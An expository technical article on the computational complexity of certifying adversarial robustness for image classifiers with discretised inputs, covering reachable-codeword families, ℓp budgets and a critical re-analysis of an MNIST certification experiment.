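# The computational complexity of certifying robustness when inputs are discretised

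## Background: robustness, certificates and discretised inputs

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "truck". Neural networks classify ordinary pictures well, but they often mislabel pictures to which someone has deliberately made small changes. An adversarial example is an altered picture that the classifier labels wrongly, although it is close to a picture the classifier labels correctly. The changes are often too faint for a person to notice.

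Certifying robustness means trying to prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples near a given image. If brightness can vary continuously, there are infinitely many nearby images, so it is impossible to check each one. Some systems, however, first round every pixel to one of a few permitted values. Only finitely many distinct images can then reach the classifier, and checking them all becomes possible in principle. Their number can still grow exponentially with the number of pixels, so the practical question is about computational complexity, or how fast the work grows with the size of the problem.

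### The robustness condition

Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let y be its correct label. The attacker replaces x by another image z. A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far z may lie from x, and the usual yardstick is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖z − x‖∞ = max over i of |z_i − x_i|.

Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.1, the attacker may change every pixel independently, making each brighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change.

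The system under attack has two parts. A discretisation T rounds each pixel of z, and a base classifier F assigns a label to the rounded image, so the label that comes out is F(T(z)). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, state the robustness condition at x as

F(T(z)) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The original image is one of the permitted z, so an image that the system already misclassifies fails the condition. The condition covers every permitted z, regardless of how an attacker might find it, how long the search would take, or whether the attacker knows F and T. If the system misclassifies any of them, the image is not robust, even if no known method would find that z.

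Robust accuracy is the probability that the condition holds for a pair (x, y) drawn from the distribution of images that the system will receive. It can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Experimenters cannot measure it directly, partly because they only have a sample of images (a routine statistical matter) and partly because, for each image in the sample, they would have to determine whether a claim holds for every z within the budget.

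### Where the discreteness comes from

Inputs become discrete in three ways, depending on whether the rounding constrains the attacker, the classifier or the person doing the verification.

A greyscale image file usually uses 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 values, and a colour file uses 8 bits each for red, green and blue, which allows about 16.8 million colours. An attacker who has to deliver an image file can use only those values. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner let their attack treat pixels as real numbers, then rounded each one to the nearest integer from 0 to 255. Rounding slightly degraded the result, but when they needed to restore its quality, adjusting one pixel value at a time always worked. They noted that rounding rarely matters for a crude attack with ε = 0.1, but does matter for attacks as fine as theirs. *Taking Care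 of The Discretization Problem* (2019), by Bu and colleagues, named the mismatch between real-valued and storable inputs "the discretization problem", analysed 35 attack methods theoretically and tested 20 open-source tools. A robustness proof that covers all real-valued inputs in a region also covers every input there that a file can store, but an image may be safe against all storable changes and still have a real-valued adversarial example between them.

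A codebook binds the classifier. The codebook is a finite list of permitted pixel values, its codewords, and T replaces each pixel by the nearest codeword before F receives the image. The simplest codebook has k evenly spaced values:

T(x)_i = ⌊(k − 1)·x_i + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1).

With k = 2, every pixel becomes black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. With k = 4, the codewords are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a pixel at 0.45 becomes 1/3. For colour images, a codeword can also be a whole colour, given as a triple of values. The attacker can still choose any z within the budget, including values between codewords, but T rounds many different z to the same image, and F must give all of them the same label. The codebook is the main case from here on because the deployed system's codebook is finite regardless of how F behaves.

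The remaining kind of discreteness exists only in the analysis. A verifier, meaning a program that tries to prove robustness, may lay a grid over a continuous region and examine the grid points. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) built such a tool, DLV, in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Neither the attacker nor the classifier rounds anything in this setting, so a proof must also cover the points between grid points. Huang and colleagues cover them by assuming that each step along the grid is "minimal", which means that no point partway along it has a class that neither end has. Checking the two ends is then enough. They defend the assumption by noting that pixels are 8-bit numbers, and they concede that exploring a region in unit steps is exhaustive "albeit impractical". Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of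 39 verification methods, warn that too coarse a grid can miss a violation. A codebook leaves no such gaps, because every value that rounds to a given codeword produces the same input to F.

### Discretisation as a defence

Codebooks were first used in this field to stop attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduced the colour depth of images, down to a single bit on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, because a smaller input space gives an attacker fewer options. It used the rounding inside a detector that compares the classifier's answers before and after it, but did not propose rounding as a defence on its own, because if every pixel is near 0.5, an attacker who sets each one to 0.49 or 0.51 can produce any black-and-white image after rounding while the original still looks plain grey. A few months later, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and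 colleagues, 2017) ran an optimiser from many random starting points, tested the rounded image after each step, and fooled the 1-bit system on every digit tried, although the average Euclidean change rose from 1.38 without rounding to 3.86 with it. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues) then proposed a more elaborate code in which each pixel becomes a row of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 at ten levels becomes 1111110000. Both schemes also hamper the standard attacks, which follow the gradient of the classifier's error, because the gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) avoided this problem by running the real system forwards and, when computing the gradient, either replacing the rounding with a smooth function that resembles it or leaving it out. This defeated colour-depth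 reduction and most of the protection that thermometer encoding had seemed to give. Chen and colleagues noticed that both schemes chose their codewords without regard to the data. They asked whether a codebook fitted to the pixel values that actually occur would do significantly better, and under what conditions discretisation works at all. For natural photographs, their answer was largely negative.

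### Attacks, certificates and exactness

The thermometer case shows how a measured accuracy under attack can mislead. Buckman and colleagues trained a version of the defence on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 0.031 (about 8 steps on the 256-value scale), it kept 80% accuracy against an attack that they had designed for the discrete code. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then brought the accuracy down to 30% with their own attack. The defence's robust accuracy on those images had therefore been at most 30% all along.

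A successful attack finds a particular z that violates the robustness condition, which proves that the classifier is not robust at that image. A failed attack shows only that one search found no such z. Accuracy under a known attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can only lower that bound. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that works best against it, which gives a tighter upper bound. They also note that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can work.

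A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues define a local certificate as any test on (x, y) whose success implies the robustness condition. This property is called soundness, and it means that the test never passes an image that is not robust. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, a sound certificate passes 70 and an attack produces a wrong label on 20. Robust accuracy on that set lies between 70% and 80%, because the other ten images are undecided.

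A test that rejects every image is sound, so a useful test must also recognise robust images. A test that recognises all of them is called complete in the verification literature, and exact certification requires both soundness and completeness. An exact procedure passes an image if and only if the robustness condition holds, so a failure proves that an adversarial example exists, whereas a test that is only sound may fail a robust image because its method is too crude. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "Boolean guarantee" for the guarantee given by a method that either confirms a property or returns a counterexample, and distinguishes it from guarantees that give approximate bounds or hold up to a stated statistical error.

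Exactness increases a verifier's running time. According to Meng and colleagues, designers of verifiers usually have to give up soundness, completeness or a guarantee of finishing in reasonable time, and recent tools mostly sacrifice completeness. They also warn that a method that is sound in theory can miss violations when implemented, because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which does not obey all the laws of real numbers. Few of the verification papers they surveyed had dealt with this problem.

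### The vocabulary of complexity

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input. For certification, this input consists of the weights of F, the codebook, the image, its label and the budget. The classes relevant here concern yes-or-no questions and are based on the worst case, which is the hardest input of each length, even if typical inputs are much easier.

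An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Running an ordinary neural network on one image takes polynomial time, because the work is proportional to the number of connections. Exponential growth is much faster. When n goes from 30 to 60, n² becomes four times as large, while 2ⁿ becomes about a billion times as large.

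A question belongs to **NP** if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that someone can check in polynomial time, even if the evidence is hard to find. "Does some allowed change give this image a wrong label?" is in NP because the altered image is the evidence, and someone can check it by running the system once. A question belongs to **coNP** if every "no" has such evidence. "Is this image robust?" is in coNP because a single adversarial example proves that the answer is "no". A defender who claims the image is robust may have no comparably short proof.

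"Complete" means something different here than it does for verifiers. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for them all. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under at least one assignment of true or false to its variables. coNP-complete is defined the same way with coNP in place of NP, and the standard example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, whether or not it is in NP itself. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. Completeness alone does not determine how much slower than polynomial time the best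 algorithm must be, so it does not imply that an algorithm has to try all 2ⁿ possibilities.

A problem that is hard in general can be manageable when one feature of the input is small. It is **fixed-parameter tractable** in a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in f(k)·nᶜ steps, where f can be any function and the exponent c does not depend on k. Suppose a town has n streets and we want to know whether guards at k junctions can watch every street. A simple search takes about 2ᵏ·n steps, which is quick for ten guards even in a very large town. An algorithm that needs nᵏ steps would not meet the definition, because the exponent of n depends on k. For a discretised image, the natural parameter is m, the number of pixels that some allowed change can move to a different codeword. These changeable pixels may number only a handful in an image with hundreds of pixels.

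## How a perturbation set becomes a finite family of images

The rounding by the discretisation T and the limit set by the ℓ∞ budget both apply to each pixel separately, so we can work out the finite family of images one pixel at a time.

### Reachable codewords

Write T(v) for the codeword to which T rounds a single pixel value v. With budget ε, an attacker can move pixel i from x_i to any value between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. The reachable codewords of the pixel are the results of rounding all of these values:

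R_i = { T(v) : |v − x_i| ≤ ε }.

In a greyscale image, two roundings are enough to find this set. As v increases, T switches from each codeword to the next at the midpoint between them, so R_i consists of T(x_i − ε), T(x_i + ε) and every codeword in between. For example, if the codewords are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the midpoints are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.45 can move anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55. That range contains 1/2, so the pixel can become either 1/3 or 2/3 and is changeable. A pixel at 0.3 can move anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. That range contains no midpoint, so the pixel always becomes 1/3.

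The ends of the scale need no separate treatment, provided that all codewords lie between 0 and 1. If x_i − ε is below 0, the attacker has to stop at 0, but any value below 0 would round to the same codeword as 0.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, use the same fact in a verifier for networks whose weights and internal signals are binary. They round each pixel to a multiple of a step s, so the values an attacker can reach correspond to the whole numbers from a to b, which they encode with b − a true-or-false variables. Setting s = 1/255 imitates 8-bit storage. They also use s = 2ε, which makes the step as wide as the attacker's range. That range then always contains a point where the rounded value changes, so every pixel has two reachable values, except possibly at the ends of the scale. A coarse codebook prevents a pixel from changing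 only if its codewords are more than 2ε apart and the pixel is not close to a midpoint between them.

### The exact family

The condition ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε holds exactly when |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, so the attacker's choices for different pixels are independent. Now pick one reachable codeword for each pixel, in any combination. For each pixel, some value within ε of x_i rounds to the chosen codeword, and the image made of these values is within the budget. The attacker can therefore produce every such combination. Conversely, every permitted image z rounds to a reachable codeword at every pixel, so no other combination can occur. The exact family is the product

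E(x) = R_1 × R_2 × … × R_n,

where n is the number of pixels, and its size is the product of the sizes:

|E(x)| = |R_1| · |R_2| · … · |R_n|.

A pixel with a single reachable codeword contributes a factor of 1 to the size of the family. If the codebook has two codewords, each of the m changeable pixels contributes a factor of 2, so the family has 2ᵐ members. With k codewords, it has between 2ᵐ and kᵐ members.

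The robustness condition is equivalent to requiring F(u) = y for every u in the finite family E(x). This involves no approximation, because E(x) is exactly the set of images T(z) for permitted z.

The plain grey image that Xu and colleagues warned about is the extreme case, because every pixel can change and the family therefore contains every black-and-white image.

The product form also holds when the budget varies by pixel. For example, an attacker who can alter only part of the image has a budget of zero for the remaining pixels, so each of those has exactly one reachable codeword.

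### The outer family

For their certificate, Chen and colleagues use a set that may be larger than the exact family. It requires only the distances from the original pixel to the codewords. Let c* be the codeword nearest to x_i. Their rule keeps a codeword c if

|x_i − c| < |x_i − c*| + 2ε,

and the outer family contains every image that uses only kept codewords.

With "≤" in place of "<", the triangle inequality proves that the rule misses nothing. Suppose the attacker moves the pixel to v, with |v − x_i| ≤ ε, and T rounds v to c. Then c is at least as close to v as c* is, so |v − c| ≤ |v − c*|. It follows that

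|x_i − c| ≤ |x_i − v| + |v − c| ≤ ε + |v − c*| ≤ ε + (|v − x_i| + |x_i − c*|) ≤ |x_i − c*| + 2ε.

Every reachable codeword therefore passes the test, so the outer family contains the exact family. Checking F on the whole outer family is sound, but it can reject a robust image, because F may mislabel a member that the attacker cannot produce.

The same inequality appears in work on nearest-prototype classifiers, which give each input the label of the closest stored example, or prototype. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) prove that an input must move by at least half the difference between its distance to the nearest prototype of another class and its distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class before the classifier's answer can change. Rounding a pixel is a small problem of this kind, in which every codeword is a prototype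 with its own class. The factor 2 in front of ε corresponds to the half in their bound.

#### Where the rule keeps too much

With codewords 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the nearest codeword is 0.8, at distance 0.1. The rule therefore keeps every codeword within 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 of the pixel, including 0.5, which is at distance 0.4. But T switches between the two codewords at 0.65, and the attacker can lower the pixel no further than 0.7, so only 0.8 is reachable.

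The proof allows for a change that brings the pixel closer to c by ε and, at the same time, takes it further from c* by ε. Both can happen only if the pixel lies between the two codewords. Here both are darker than the pixel, so darkening it at first brings it closer to both. In general, if c < c* < x_i, reaching the midpoint requires

ε ≥ (c* − c)/2 + (x_i − c*),

whereas the rule keeps c as soon as ε ≥ (c* − c)/2. The error is the distance from the pixel to its nearest codeword. In the example, the attacker needs a budget of 0.25, but the rule already keeps 0.5 at a budget of 0.15.

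The rule can also keep too much because it compares each codeword only with c*. If the codewords are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the pixel is at 0.1 and ε = 0.35, the attacker can raise the pixel to at most 0.45, which is nearest to 0.4. The rule still keeps 0.8, because its distance from the pixel is 0.7, which is below 0.1 + 2ε = 0.8. Comparing a value with c* is enough to tell whether the pixel has left its original codeword, but listing the codewords it can reach requires comparing the codewords with one another.

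#### Ties

A rule that keeps only codewords whose distance from the pixel is strictly less than the nearest codeword's distance plus 2ε can miss a reachable codeword. For example, if the codewords are 0 and 1, the pixel is at 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the rule drops codeword 1 because its distance, 0.6, equals the threshold of 0.4 + 0.2. But an attacker can move the pixel to 0.5, which the usual rounding formula turns into 1. A certifier that ignores this codeword could certify an image that is not robust.

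The gap comes from two steps in the proof by Chen and colleagues. They treat the attacker's change as smaller than ε, although the budget permits exactly ε, and they treat a dropped codeword as lying beyond the threshold, although it may lie on it. Using "at most" in the rule repairs both steps, however T resolves ties. The repaired rule may keep one codeword too many. For example, if a pixel at 0.6 can fall only to 0.5, which rounds up to 1, it cannot reach the codeword 0, but the rule still keeps 0.

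Such ties can arise with ordinary image files, since the stored value 102 is exactly 0.4 of the full scale of 255. They matter only if the attacker can submit real-valued pixels, because the midpoint 0.5 corresponds to 127.5, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

#### When the outer family is exact

When 0 and 1 are the only codewords, every pixel value lies between them. For a pixel at or below 0.5, the rule keeps the codeword 1 if 1 − x_i ≤ x_i + 2ε. This simplifies to 0.5 − x_i ≤ ε, which is also the condition for a perturbation to move the pixel to the midpoint. The same calculation works for pixels above 0.5, so the outer family equals the exact family, apart from ties. A pixel is changeable if it lies within ε of 0.5, and m is the number of changeable pixels.

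Two codewords elsewhere on the scale work equally well if they are more than 2ε apart. A pixel outside the interval between them then has only one reachable codeword, and the rule keeps only that one. In their MNIST codebook, Chen and colleagues placed the second codeword more than 0.6 from the first, and they report certificates for budgets up to 0.3. The difference between the two families therefore cannot have hurt their results on those digits, apart from ties, though it can matter with larger codebooks.

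#### Colour codewords

If each codeword is a whole colour, the product has one factor per colour pixel, and the result depends on how T measures the distance between colours. The triangle inequality still applies, but 2ε must be replaced by twice the largest distance, measured that way, that a permitted change can move a colour. Changing all three channels by ε moves a colour by √3·ε in Euclidean distance and by 3ε in Manhattan distance (the sum of the changes in the three channels), so 2ε becomes 2√3·ε or 6ε.

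Leaving 2ε in place can make the test unsound. Suppose T uses Manhattan distance with only black and white as codewords, the pixel has 0.4 in every channel, and ε = 0.15. The pixel's distances to black and white are 1.2 and 1.8, so the threshold of 1.2 + 2ε = 1.5 excludes white. But the attacker can raise every channel to 0.55, and the pixel then rounds to white.

For Euclidean rounding, Voráček and Hein give an exact formula, which ignores the ends of the scale. The smallest per-channel change that makes a colour x as close to c as to c* is

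(‖x − c‖₂² − ‖x − c*‖₂²) / (2‖c − c*‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the Manhattan length. For the greyscale example with codewords 0.5 and 0.8, this gives (0.16 − 0.01)/0.6 = 0.25, as before. They also show that taking the ends of the scale into account can enlarge the region they can certify. Some combinations of distance and budget make the exact calculation NP-hard as the number of dimensions grows, but a colour has only three, so finding the reachable codewords of one pixel remains cheap.

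### How large the families are

Even without a codebook, the inputs that a file can store form a finite family. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes each image as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values of one byte each. A common budget for these images is ε = 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses it to compare 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The attacker can leave each stored value alone, lower it by 1 to 8 steps or raise it by 1 to 8 steps, which gives 17 options. The image therefore has up to

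17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

stored neighbours, counting the image itself. Values near 0 or 255 have fewer options, but even an image made entirely of 0s and 255s has 9 options per value and about 10²⁹³¹ neighbours.

Suppose T now rounds each of the 3,072 values to 0 or 1. With the same budget, only stored values from 120 to 135, which are 16 of the 256 possible values, can cross the midpoint. If an image's values were spread evenly over the scale, 192 of them could round either way, and the exact family would have 2¹⁹² ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁷ members. That is still far too many to list, but the power of ten has fallen from 3,780 to 57.

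Two codewords are much better suited to MNIST, where Chen and colleagues found a median of 47 changeable pixels among the 784 in each image. A family with m = 47 has

2⁴⁷ = 140,737,488,355,328 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴

members. By comparison, any budget of at least 0.1 gives each pixel at least 26 storable values, so the same image has at least 26⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹¹⁰⁹ stored neighbours before rounding.

Discretisation thus makes the set of inputs finite and also merges most of the inputs that were distinct in storage. If a pixel has the stored value 120 and the budget is 25 steps, the attacker has 51 options, from 95 to 145. The 33 values up to 127 become 0 and the other 18 become 1, so only two options remain. For a pixel at 60 with the same budget, all 51 options become 0. Chen and colleagues describe the merged inputs as equivalence classes, where two images belong to the same class if T sends them to the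 same result. The size of the exact family is the number of classes that the attacker can reach.

Merging can work against an attacker even when the codebook is just the 256 values of an image file. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu et al.) tested 20 attack tools and measured how often their attacks still worked after rounding to those values. The success rate fell for 14 of the tools, and by more than 50 percentage points for eight of them, because many of the real-valued adversarial examples rounded to harmless images.

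The images in a small family can still differ greatly. With the codewords 0 and 1, a pixel that crosses the midpoint flips between black and white, even if the attacker moved it by only 0.01. In a family with 47 changeable pixels, two images can have opposite values at all 47. So even if F is robust to changes of size ε, it may label these images differently.

### Budgets that couple the pixels

The product form depends on each pixel having an allowance of its own. It fails if the pixels have to share one.

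The simplest shared budget is a limit on the number of changed pixels, which is an ℓ0 budget. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes such an attack on black-and-white images as a mask with one entry per pixel, where 1 means "flip this pixel" and 0 means "leave it". The budget limits the number of 1s. For an image of 784 binary pixels and at most three changes, the possible masks number

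1 + 784 + 306,936 + 80,007,984 = 80,315,705,

where the terms count the masks with zero, one, two and three flips. Every pixel can take both values, so the product of the reachable sets would contain all 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ binary images, including the one with every pixel flipped.

With k codewords, each changed pixel has k − 1 alternatives, and the count for at most t changes becomes

Σ (from j = 0 to t) C(n, j)·(k − 1)ʲ,

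where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j pixels out of n. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, study this kind of budget on a grid of evenly spaced pixel values. With all 256 stored values available, three changes in a 784-pixel image already give about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ images. For a fixed t, the count grows like nᵗ, which is polynomial in n, but the exponent rises with every additional change. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, put the number of ways to choose five pixels in a 28 × 28 image at about 2.4 × 10¹².

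Replacing a budget shared across pixels with a separate allowance for each pixel can make a certificate useless. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, note that the smallest box containing all images with at most t changed pixels is the entire input space, even when t is small. Any classifier that uses more than one label fails a robustness test on that box, so certificates for these budgets must account for the limit on the number of changed pixels.

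The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all changes, and the ℓ2 norm also make pixels share. With the codewords 0 and 1, switching pixel i costs at least a_i = |x_i − 0.5|, the distance to the midpoint. The attacker can switch a set of pixels together if their combined cost fits the budget. Consider three pixels at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, whose costs are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, under different budgets:

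| Budget | Condition for switching a set of pixels | Size of the exact family |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.26 | largest a_i ≤ ε | 8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.26 | sum of a_i² ≤ ε² | 7 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.26 | sum of a_i ≤ ε | 5 |
| ℓ0, at most 2 pixels | number of pixels ≤ 2 | 7 |

Each pixel can switch by itself in all four cases, so each pixel's set of reachable values is the same across the cases. The families differ only in which combinations of switches they allow. Under the ℓ1 budget, for example, the first two pixels can switch together with a total change of 0.25, but no other pair can.

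A change to an image has ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms at least as large as its ℓ∞ norm, so an outer family for an ℓ∞ budget also covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets with the same ε. A certificate based on that family remains sound, but the family can be extremely loose. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, which Bunzel also uses, is 0.5. With two codewords per channel, every value is within 0.5 of the midpoint, so the attacker can switch any one of the 3,072 values to the other codeword, and the product contains all 2³⁰⁷² possible rounded images. But if each value is 0.1 from the midpoint, the attacker can switch at most 25 of them together, because 25 × 0.1² = 0.5².

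Sharing also reduces the number of stored neighbours. Suppose the attacker has eight steps to divide among all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, instead of eight steps for each value. To change exactly j values, the attacker chooses which ones, a direction for each, and how many steps each receives. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the total is

Σ (from j = 0 to 8) C(3072, j)·2ʲ·C(8, j) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵,

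compared with 10³⁷⁸⁰ for the separate allowances.

A coupled family can be easy to count even though it is not a product. For an ℓ1 budget and two codewords, a program can go through the pixels one by one, keeping a table of how many sets of switches require each possible total ℓ1 change. With stored pixel values, these totals are multiples of half a step, so the table stays small. The program quickly gives the size of the family, but not the labels F assigns to its members.

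The discretisation itself can also couple pixels if it computes a separate codebook for each image. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) analyses a scheme that splits the pixels at the midpoint between the two most distant colours in the image. Suppose an image has only two greys, a and a + w. An attack changes the darkest and lightest values by at most ε each, so the midpoint also moves by at most ε and is at least a + w/2 − ε. The dark pixels are at most a + ε, so they stay below the midpoint if ε < w/4, and by the same argument the light pixels stay above it. No pixel can then change groups. If the codebook were instead fixed, with its boundary next to one of the two greys, the attacker could switch every pixel of that grey independently.

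## Certifying an image by checking every member of the family

The most direct way to use a finite family is to run the base classifier F on every member. Chen, Wu and colleagues proposed this as a certificate in the first version of their paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization* (2018), which also recommended codebooks as a defence even for photographs. In the version published in June 2019, they had mostly given up on the defence but kept the certificate.

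### The procedure

The inputs are an image x, its label y, a budget ε and a number b that limits the work.

1. For every pixel, list the codewords to which it might round after a change within the budget.
2. Multiply the lengths of these lists to get the size of the family. If the size exceeds 2ᵇ, give up and record the image as "unable".
3. Otherwise, run F on the members one after another. If F gives any of them a label other than y, record the image as "failed".
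4. If F gives all of them the label y, record the image as "certified".

The first two steps take almost no time. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, they require 784 short lists and one product. Nearly all the time is spent running F. The procedure uses only F's outputs, not its weights or gradients, so F could be a neural network, a decision tree or a program on someone else's server.

A certified image is robust whether the lists give the exact family or an outer one. If F mislabels a member u of the exact family, x is not robust, because the attacker can produce u. (If u is T(x), F was already wrong about the unaltered image.) If the family is an outer one, x may still be robust, because the attacker may be unable to produce u.

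For greyscale images, it is easy to check whether the attacker can produce u. The procedure rounds x_i − ε and x_i + ε for each pixel and checks whether u_i lies between the two results. If it does at every pixel, the attacker can produce u. Otherwise, the procedure can discard u. With this check, an outer family never causes a false failure, but the procedure still wastes time on members the attacker cannot produce, and these can needlessly push an image over the cap.

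A result of "unable" does not indicate whether the image is robust. The size of the family depends on the image, the codebook and the budget, and the procedure stops before running F. Chen and colleagues count these images as not certified. The procedure therefore remains sound with a cap, but it is no longer complete.

### What a cap means in time

Suppose a computer can run F on a million images a second. Certifying a single image x then takes about 34 seconds if its family has 2²⁵ members, and about 18 minutes if it has 2³⁰.

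With two codewords, each further changeable pixel doubles the time. The computer needs almost 13 days for 40 changeable pixels and about four and a half years for 47, the median that Chen and colleagues found on MNIST. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more changeable pixels in the same time.

These times apply to robust images, because the procedure must run F on every member before it can certify the image. A non-robust image may take much less time if the procedure checks a mislabelled member early.

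### The MNIST experiment

Chen and colleagues ran the procedure on the 10,000 MNIST test images with two codewords, 0 and 1. They lowered the cap as the budget grew, "for computational reasons". The last column below is the number of certified images divided by the number whose families they could check (certified plus failed).

| ε | Cap | Certified | Failed | Unable | Certified, of those checked |
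|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 2⁰ | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 2³⁰ | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% | 97.9% |
| 0.10 | 2³⁰ | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.15 | 2²⁶ | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% | 97.4% |
| 0.20 | 2²⁵ | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% | 97.4% |
| 0.25 | 2²⁵ | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% | 98.6% |
| 0.30 | 2²⁵ | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% | 99.5% |

When ε = 0, each family has one member, so the top row is the system's accuracy on unaltered images. That accuracy is close to the 98.17% that Chen and colleagues report for an adversarially trained network (one whose training images included attacked ones) whose inputs are discretised with this codebook. They also plot the certificates beside that network's accuracy under attack, so it is almost certainly the network they certified.

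Up to ε = 0.10, the procedure settles 98.7% of the images, and its failure rate is only 0.37 percentage points higher than the error rate on unaltered images. At larger ε, the certified share falls from 96.43% to 69.01% and eventually to 4.31%.

The cap causes this collapse. If the classifier's vulnerability were the cause, failures would rise with the budget, but they fall from 227 images at ε = 0.10 to two at ε = 0.30. Those 227 images cannot have become robust, because a larger budget only adds members to the family. At least 225 of them must have moved to the "unable" column, where the procedure no longer detects their adversarial examples. Carrying failures over from smaller budgets would improve the table without any further checks, and would put at least 2.27% of images in the "failed" column of every later row.

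The changing cap also makes neighbouring rows hard to compare. Between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15 the limit drops from 30 changeable pixels to 26, so some of the jump in the "unable" column comes from the lower limit and not from the larger budget. Keeping the cap at 2³⁰ would have allowed 16 times as much work per image. It would not have rescued the bottom row if the median of 47 applies there, since at least half of the images would still have been too large. (That median must belong to a budget above 0.15, where more than 70% of the images had at most 26 changeable pixels.)

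The 433 images that the procedure could check at ε = 0.30 are the ones with the fewest changeable pixels and may well be the easiest, so we can't conclude from the last column that about 97% of all the images are robust at that budget. The best upper bound comes from an attack, which left the adversarially trained network with 97.24% accuracy at ε = 0.3. Robust accuracy on these test images therefore lies between 4.31% and 97.24%. At ε = 0.10 the procedure itself gives both bounds, 96.43% and 97.73%, because each failure it finds is a real misclassification.

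The first version of the paper has the sound codeword rule, which handles ties with "at most" where the published version has "less than". If the experiment used the published rule, each row certifies robustness only to changes strictly smaller than ε. With 8-bit test images, this can matter only at ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.30, the only positive budgets in the table for which a stored value lies exactly ε from the midpoint.

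### From the test images to the whole distribution

The table describes 10,000 particular images, but robust accuracy concerns the whole distribution of images. To estimate it from the table, we have to allow for the possibility that this sample was lucky.

Write ŝ for the certified share of N test images and s for the share that the procedure would certify over the whole distribution. Because certification is sound, robust accuracy is at least s. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, gives

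s ≥ ŝ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Chen and colleagues took δ = 0.01. With N = 10,000, the square root is 0.0152, so the correction is about 1.5 percentage points whatever the value of ŝ.

They cite Hoeffding's inequality, but the bound they print is

(1 − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )) · ŝ,

which subtracts 1.5% *of ŝ*. Hoeffding's inequality does not imply this. When ŝ is close to 1 the two corrections nearly agree, but for small ŝ the printed one almost vanishes.

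| ε | Certified (ŝ) | Printed bound | Bound from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.1% | 96.61% | 96.58% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 95.95% | 95.91% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 94.97% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 67.96% | 67.49% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 24.58% | 23.44% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 10.21% | 8.85% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 4.24% | 2.79% |

At ε = 0.30, the printed bound of 4.24% is not a valid 99% confidence bound. If the true rate were 4.24%, a sample of 10,000 images would contain 431 or more certified ones over a third of the time. For a 99% lower bound, that probability must be at most 1%.

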